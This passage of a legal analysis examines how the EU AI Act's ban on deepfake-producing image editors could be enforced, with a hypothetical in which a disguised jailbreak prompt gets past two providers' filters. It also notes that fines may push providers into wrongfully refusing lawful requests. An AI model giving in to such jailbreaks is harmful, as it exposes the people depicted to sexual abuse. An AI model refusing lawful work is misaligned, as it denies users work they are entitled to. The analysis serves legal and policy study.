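Article 74 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 74*, applies the EU's general regulation on market surveillance to all AI systems the Act covers. That regulation lets authorities obtain products under a false identity, so an inspector can open an ordinary account and try the reported jailbreak. If nothing else will remove a serious risk, an authority can also require that access to a website be restricted. That may be the only useful measure against a nudifier whose operator has no known address.

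The AI Office cannot freely use evidence from the Commission's cases under the Digital Services Act. Recital 32 allows officials to use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the Commission obtained internal reports about Grok while investigating X as a platform, the AI Office would probably have to request them again.

Before it finds a breach, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file, with limits to protect confidential information. It can then order the company to comply within a set period, restrict the system or take it off the market, and impose a fine. The company can also offer commitments, such as a new filter and regular outside tests. If the AI Office accepts them, they become binding and the case ends without a finding on whether the company broke the law. Users get better protection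 sooner this way. But if most early cases end with commitments, other providers will learn little about what "adequate" means, even though the AI Office has to publish the main content of each decision.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Article 99 uses the lower figure for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million, and a nudifier site with a turnover of €2 million up to €140,000. An order that takes the nudifier site offline matters more than the fine. A company that disobeys the AI Office can also face daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover, or about €137,000 a day for the larger company.

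Article 75c lists infringements of "any applicable provision" under the Act's middle tier of fines, which is capped at €15 million or 3 per cent. A company could argue that this cap applies to every case the AI Office brings. The argument will probably fail, because the same article also refers to the top tier, which exists for banned practices, and the Commission gives 7 per cent as the maximum.

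If the AI Office fines a company, the company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Challenges to a national authority's decisions go to national courts, which can ask the Court of Justice what the ban means.

### A precedent from a data breach

On 15 July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computer system and published personal data from it. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone might use the data to blackmail, assault or kidnap her. The first court dismissed her claim because outsiders had carried out the attack and she had not proved any failure in the agency's security.

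The GDPR requires anyone who controls personal data to take "appropriate" security measures, in light of the state of the art, the cost and the risk. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case referred by Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the measures were inappropriate. The GDPR is meant to reduce the risk of a breach, not eliminate it. Controllers must also be able to show that they complied, which would be pointless if every breach proved that they had not.

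The Court then put the burden of proof on the agency. A claimant does not have to show that the security was poor, because that requirement would make the right to compensation much less effective. She cannot inspect the agency's servers, but the agency can explain what it installed and why.

National judges must also examine what the measures were, how the agency applied them and what effect they had in practice, so a well-written security policy is not enough. Judges need not order an expert report in every case, and a recent review by an independent public authority may make one unnecessary. They cannot treat a favourable report as conclusive.

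Finally, the agency could not escape liability just because criminals had carried out the attack, but it could by proving that any failure of its own had not caused the damage. The ruling covers fear as well as financial loss. *Cybercrime* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, confirms that fear of misuse can in itself be damage.

The Court's adviser, the Advocate General, had earlier called this liability for presumed fault. According to SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties*, he thought judges should weigh the victim's interests against the controller's economic interests and technological capacity.

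### How much of the ruling applies to the ban

The first part applies easily to the ban. The ban also requires adequate measures against hostile outsiders, and recital 12 accepts safeguards that only reduce the likelihood of a forbidden picture, so a court could hardly treat one such picture as conclusive proof of a breach. But the provider could not defend itself simply by blaming the user, since the ban requires providers to plan for foreseeable misuse.

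The burden of proof would probably fall on the AI Office. In the Bulgarian case, the Court put it on the controller because the GDPR expressly requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance. Article 5 of the AI Act has no such rule, and it makes the lack of adequate safeguards part of the offence. The Bulgarian case was also a claim for compensation, while the AI Office would be imposing a fine. In competition cases, where fines are similarly large, the EU courts make the Commission prove the infringement and give the company the benefit of any doubt.

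An authority could reply that recital 12 calls for measures that "demonstrably" prevent the harmful output or make it less likely. That is a reasonable argument for requiring providers to keep evidence, but a single word in a recital is a weak basis for reversing the burden of proof in a case about a fine of €70 million. Who bears the burden may matter less in practice, because the AI Office can demand the provider's test results, and a provider that has none will have little evidence to offer against an inspector who has reproduced the jailbreak.

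Victims may have a better route through the GDPR itself. Shultz and colleagues argue that a sexual deepfake of an identifiable politician involves processing personal data without a lawful basis. If a court accepted that the company running the image editor was a controller, alone or jointly with the user, the company would have to prove that its security measures were appropriate. It would argue that the user alone decided to make the picture, and that security rules protect stored data from intruders and don't cover what users do with photographs they upload. The Bulgarian ruling does not resolve either of these serious arguments. The ban also leaves victims free to use national laws on privacy and image rights.

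### Failure to prevent in British law

Some offences in British criminal law openly shift the burden of proof to the defendant. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if a person associated with it, such as an employee or agent, pays a bribe to win business for it. The prosecutor does not have to show that any director knew. The company has a defence if it proves it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. Parliament created similar offences in 2017, for helping others to evade tax, and in 2023, for fraud. Both allow a defence of reasonable procedures, but the fraud offence applies only to large organisations.

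These offences combine features of an obligation of result and an obligation of means. A company can be taken to court solely because the bad outcome occurred, but it will be acquitted if it took good precautions. It therefore has a strong reason to record what it did and why before anything goes wrong.

The same design could work for sexual deepfakes, because making them is already a crime in England and Wales. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly (Bailie, 2026), explains that a 2025 act forbids intentionally creating an intimate image of another person without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. A new offence could make the provider liable whenever a user broke this law with its system, unless the provider had reasonable safeguards.

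The difficulty is that an AI company has a weaker link to the offender than an employer has to its staff. An employer chooses its staff, trains them and profits from the contracts they win, so it is fair to make it answer for their bribes. The user of an image editor is a stranger acting for private reasons. Parliament would have to extend a company's liability from the acts of people who act for it to the acts of people who only use its service, a much larger group that is much harder to supervise.

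Shultz and colleagues avoid part of this problem. In October 2026 they proposed that the EU adopt failure-to-prevent liability "on the British model" for app stores, payment providers, hosting companies and domain registrars. An app store has a contract with each developer and can examine an app before listing it, so its relationship with developers resembles employment more than an image editor's relationship with its users does. The model suits registrars less well, because a registrar may know little about a website beyond its name and the customer's details. For a registrar, reasonable procedures might only mean acting promptly on reports.

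British legislators have been more cautious about the companies that build AI models. *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in April they supported a 48-hour deadline for removing non-consensual intimate images and criminal liability for senior executives whose companies fail to remove them. They rejected proposals to criminalise the developers of harmful chatbots. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, the government could extend to AI services some of the duties that now apply to social networks and search engines.

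### Which date's state of the art counts

An authority might rule in 2029 on a 2027 jailbreak that defeated a 2025 filter. It would have to choose whether to judge the filter by the technology available when the system was released, when it was last updated, or when the incident occurred. It should not judge the filter by 2029 technology, because no provider could have installed a filter that did not yet exist.

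Providers will prefer to have safeguards judged as of the release date, because the ban forbids *placing on the market*, which happens only when a system first becomes available. But if only that date counted, a filter that was good in 2025 would remain adequate for as long as the service ran, and releasing a new version could weaken a company's legal position.

Other parts of the ban point to later dates. Safeguards must be able to correct "observed or reported misuse", which people can observe only after release. A substantial update may also create a new system with its own release date. Recital 39, on a grace period for older high-risk systems, offers some support by analogy. Under it, later units of an unchanged system share the first unit's date, but a significant design change ends the grace period. By the same logic, every download of an unchanged image editor would keep the original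 release date, while a redesigned version could get a new one.

The Bulgarian ruling does not settle the date. It refers to the GDPR's rule that controllers must review their measures and update them where necessary, so the Court of Justice would accept an official review as evidence only if it was recent. But the ban contains no general duty to update.

The most defensible solution is to judge prevention and correction as of different dates. A court would judge the preventive safeguards by what was known and available when the provider released the system, and again at each substantial update. It would judge the correction by what a competent provider could have done after learning of the misuse. The date of the incident would then matter mainly for deciding what the provider should have known. For example, a provider would struggle to argue that it could not have known about a jailbreak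 that had been circulating for six months.

For a hosted service, this comes close to a continuing duty. Once victims have reported that a filter fails, leaving it in place is a failure to correct, however good it was at launch. The exception is an old filter that nobody has complained about. Even if better filters have since reached the market, nothing clearly obliges the provider to install one unless there is an update or a report. Legislators could fill this gap by adding to Article 5 the GDPR's sentence about review and updates.

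### Two providers and one jailbreak

Two hypothetical companies, Marlow and Tarn, each run an image editor on their own general-purpose model. Marlow launched its editor in January 2027. It filters both requests and finished pictures, hired outside attackers to test the filters, and keeps detailed logs. Tarn launched in March 2025 with a single filter on requests, which was good at the time, and has not changed the filter or the editor since.

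On 1 March 2027 someone posts a prompt that disguises a request to undress the person in a photograph. It works on both editors, and the next morning each company receives a complaint from a victim. Marlow stops accepting photographs of people that day and installs a retrained filter on 5 March. Marlow finds from its logs that its editor produced 400 forbidden pictures. Tarn takes six weeks to respond and then blocks only the exact wording of the prompt, so users get around the block by changing a few words. Tarn kept no logs, so it cannot say how many forbidden pictures its editor produced.

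| Element of the ban | Marlow | Tarn | Could a court go either way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market or putting into service | Yes, after the ban began to apply | Yes, but 21 months before | Yes, for Tarn |
| Forbidden material is the intended purpose | No | No | No |
| Outcome is reasonably foreseeable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outcome is reproducible | Yes, once the prompt was public | Yes, once the prompt was public | Yes, if the court looks only at the release date |
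| No significant technical modification needed | Yes, a prompt is enough | Yes, a prompt is enough | No |
| Safeguards are adequate and reliably prevent the outcome | Probably | Probably not | Yes, for Marlow |
| Provider can correct reported misuse | Yes | No | Hardly |

Although Tarn was the careless company, it has the better technical argument, because it can say that it placed its editor on the market before the ban existed. The Act's transitional rule spares many older high-risk systems, but it applies "without prejudice" to Article 5, which suggests that legislators did not want to protect old systems from the bans. Tarn's argument would also exempt almost every image editor on sale in December 2026, including the version of Grok that prompted the ban. A court would probably reject it, although the ban does not expressly say that it covers systems already on the market.

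The word "reliably" makes Marlow's case difficult. If Marlow has logged 200,000 forbidden requests since launch, the 400 failures are 0.2 per cent of them, and a court could call that reliable. But all 400 failures came from one kind of prompt, which the filters missed nearly every time until Marlow stopped accepting photographs. A court that looked at these prompts separately could find that the filters did not reliably block them. Marlow's best evidence would be the dated reports from its outside testers, if they show that it had looked for disguised requests and fixed the weaknesses the testers found.

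Tarn might also argue that better safeguards would have made no difference on 1 March, because the prompt defeated Marlow's newer filters. That could help Tarn against a GDPR compensation claim over pictures from the first day, since a controller is not liable if its own failure did not cause the damage. It would not help with pictures from April, when Marlow's repair was already working. The argument would also do little against a fine, because the ban concerns the state of the system and does not require proof that the missing safeguard would have stopped a particular picture.

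The AI Office would probably close Marlow's case or accept commitments from the company. It would probably order Tarn to replace its filter and pay a fine. If Tarn has 120 employees and a turnover of €40 million, its fine cannot exceed €2.8 million. Marlow, with a turnover of €1 billion, could have been fined up to €70 million for a much smaller failure. But the AI Office must consider negligence, the number of people affected and the company's efforts to limit the harm when it sets the actual amount.

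The people in Marlow's 400 pictures would get nothing from either outcome, because fines go into the EU budget. If Marlow could also prove in court that its safeguards were appropriate, they might receive no compensation from it. An obligation of means leaves victims to bear some of the harm when the company was careful, unless they can find and sue the users who made the pictures.

### Objections

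Judges see a jailbreak only after it has worked, when it tends to look obvious. A prompt that thousands of users have copied seems like something any competent tester would have tried. This bias is hard to remove, but an authority could limit it by asking experts to assess the provider's safeguards as they stood before the incident, without telling them which attack succeeded. The authority could also check how many other services the same prompt defeated. If the prompt got past every careful provider on the same day, that is some evidence that it was hard to foresee, although safeguards across a whole industry can also be inadequate.

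The threat of a fine gives providers another reason to refuse lawful requests, and the complaints procedure strengthens that incentive. A victim of a deepfake can complain to the authority, but a photographer whose image-editing tool refuses a lawful picture has no claim under the ban. The AI Office will therefore hear mostly about failures to block. To correct for this, it could ask for the provider's rate of wrongful refusals in every investigation and include a limit on that rate in any commitments.

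Smaller companies may object that large ones set the state of the art and then win cases because they can afford the evidence. Marlow's logs, outside testers and lawyers all cost money. The ban requires safeguards to be reasonable for the specific system, and a court could follow the Advocate General in taking technological capacity into account. But a deepfake made with a small company's editing tool harms the person in it as much as any other. A small company that cannot afford good filters can still refuse photographs of people, which costs little to build. The cost of proof is harder to avoid, so a free official test that any provider could run, keeping the results on file, would help more than a lower standard.

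The last objection is that authorities lack the staff to judge these cases. EU legislators wrote in recital 29 that the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but left the funding to the normal budget procedure. The AI Office can appoint outside experts, borrow investigators from member states if their authorities agree, and recover the full cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules. But it has to pay those costs first, and it can't recover them if it loses. A small team will therefore tend to pursue companies like Tarn and settle with companies like Marlow, which is a sensible use of limited staff. For the nudifier sites, national authorities will need investigators who can trace operators more than engineers who can assess filters.
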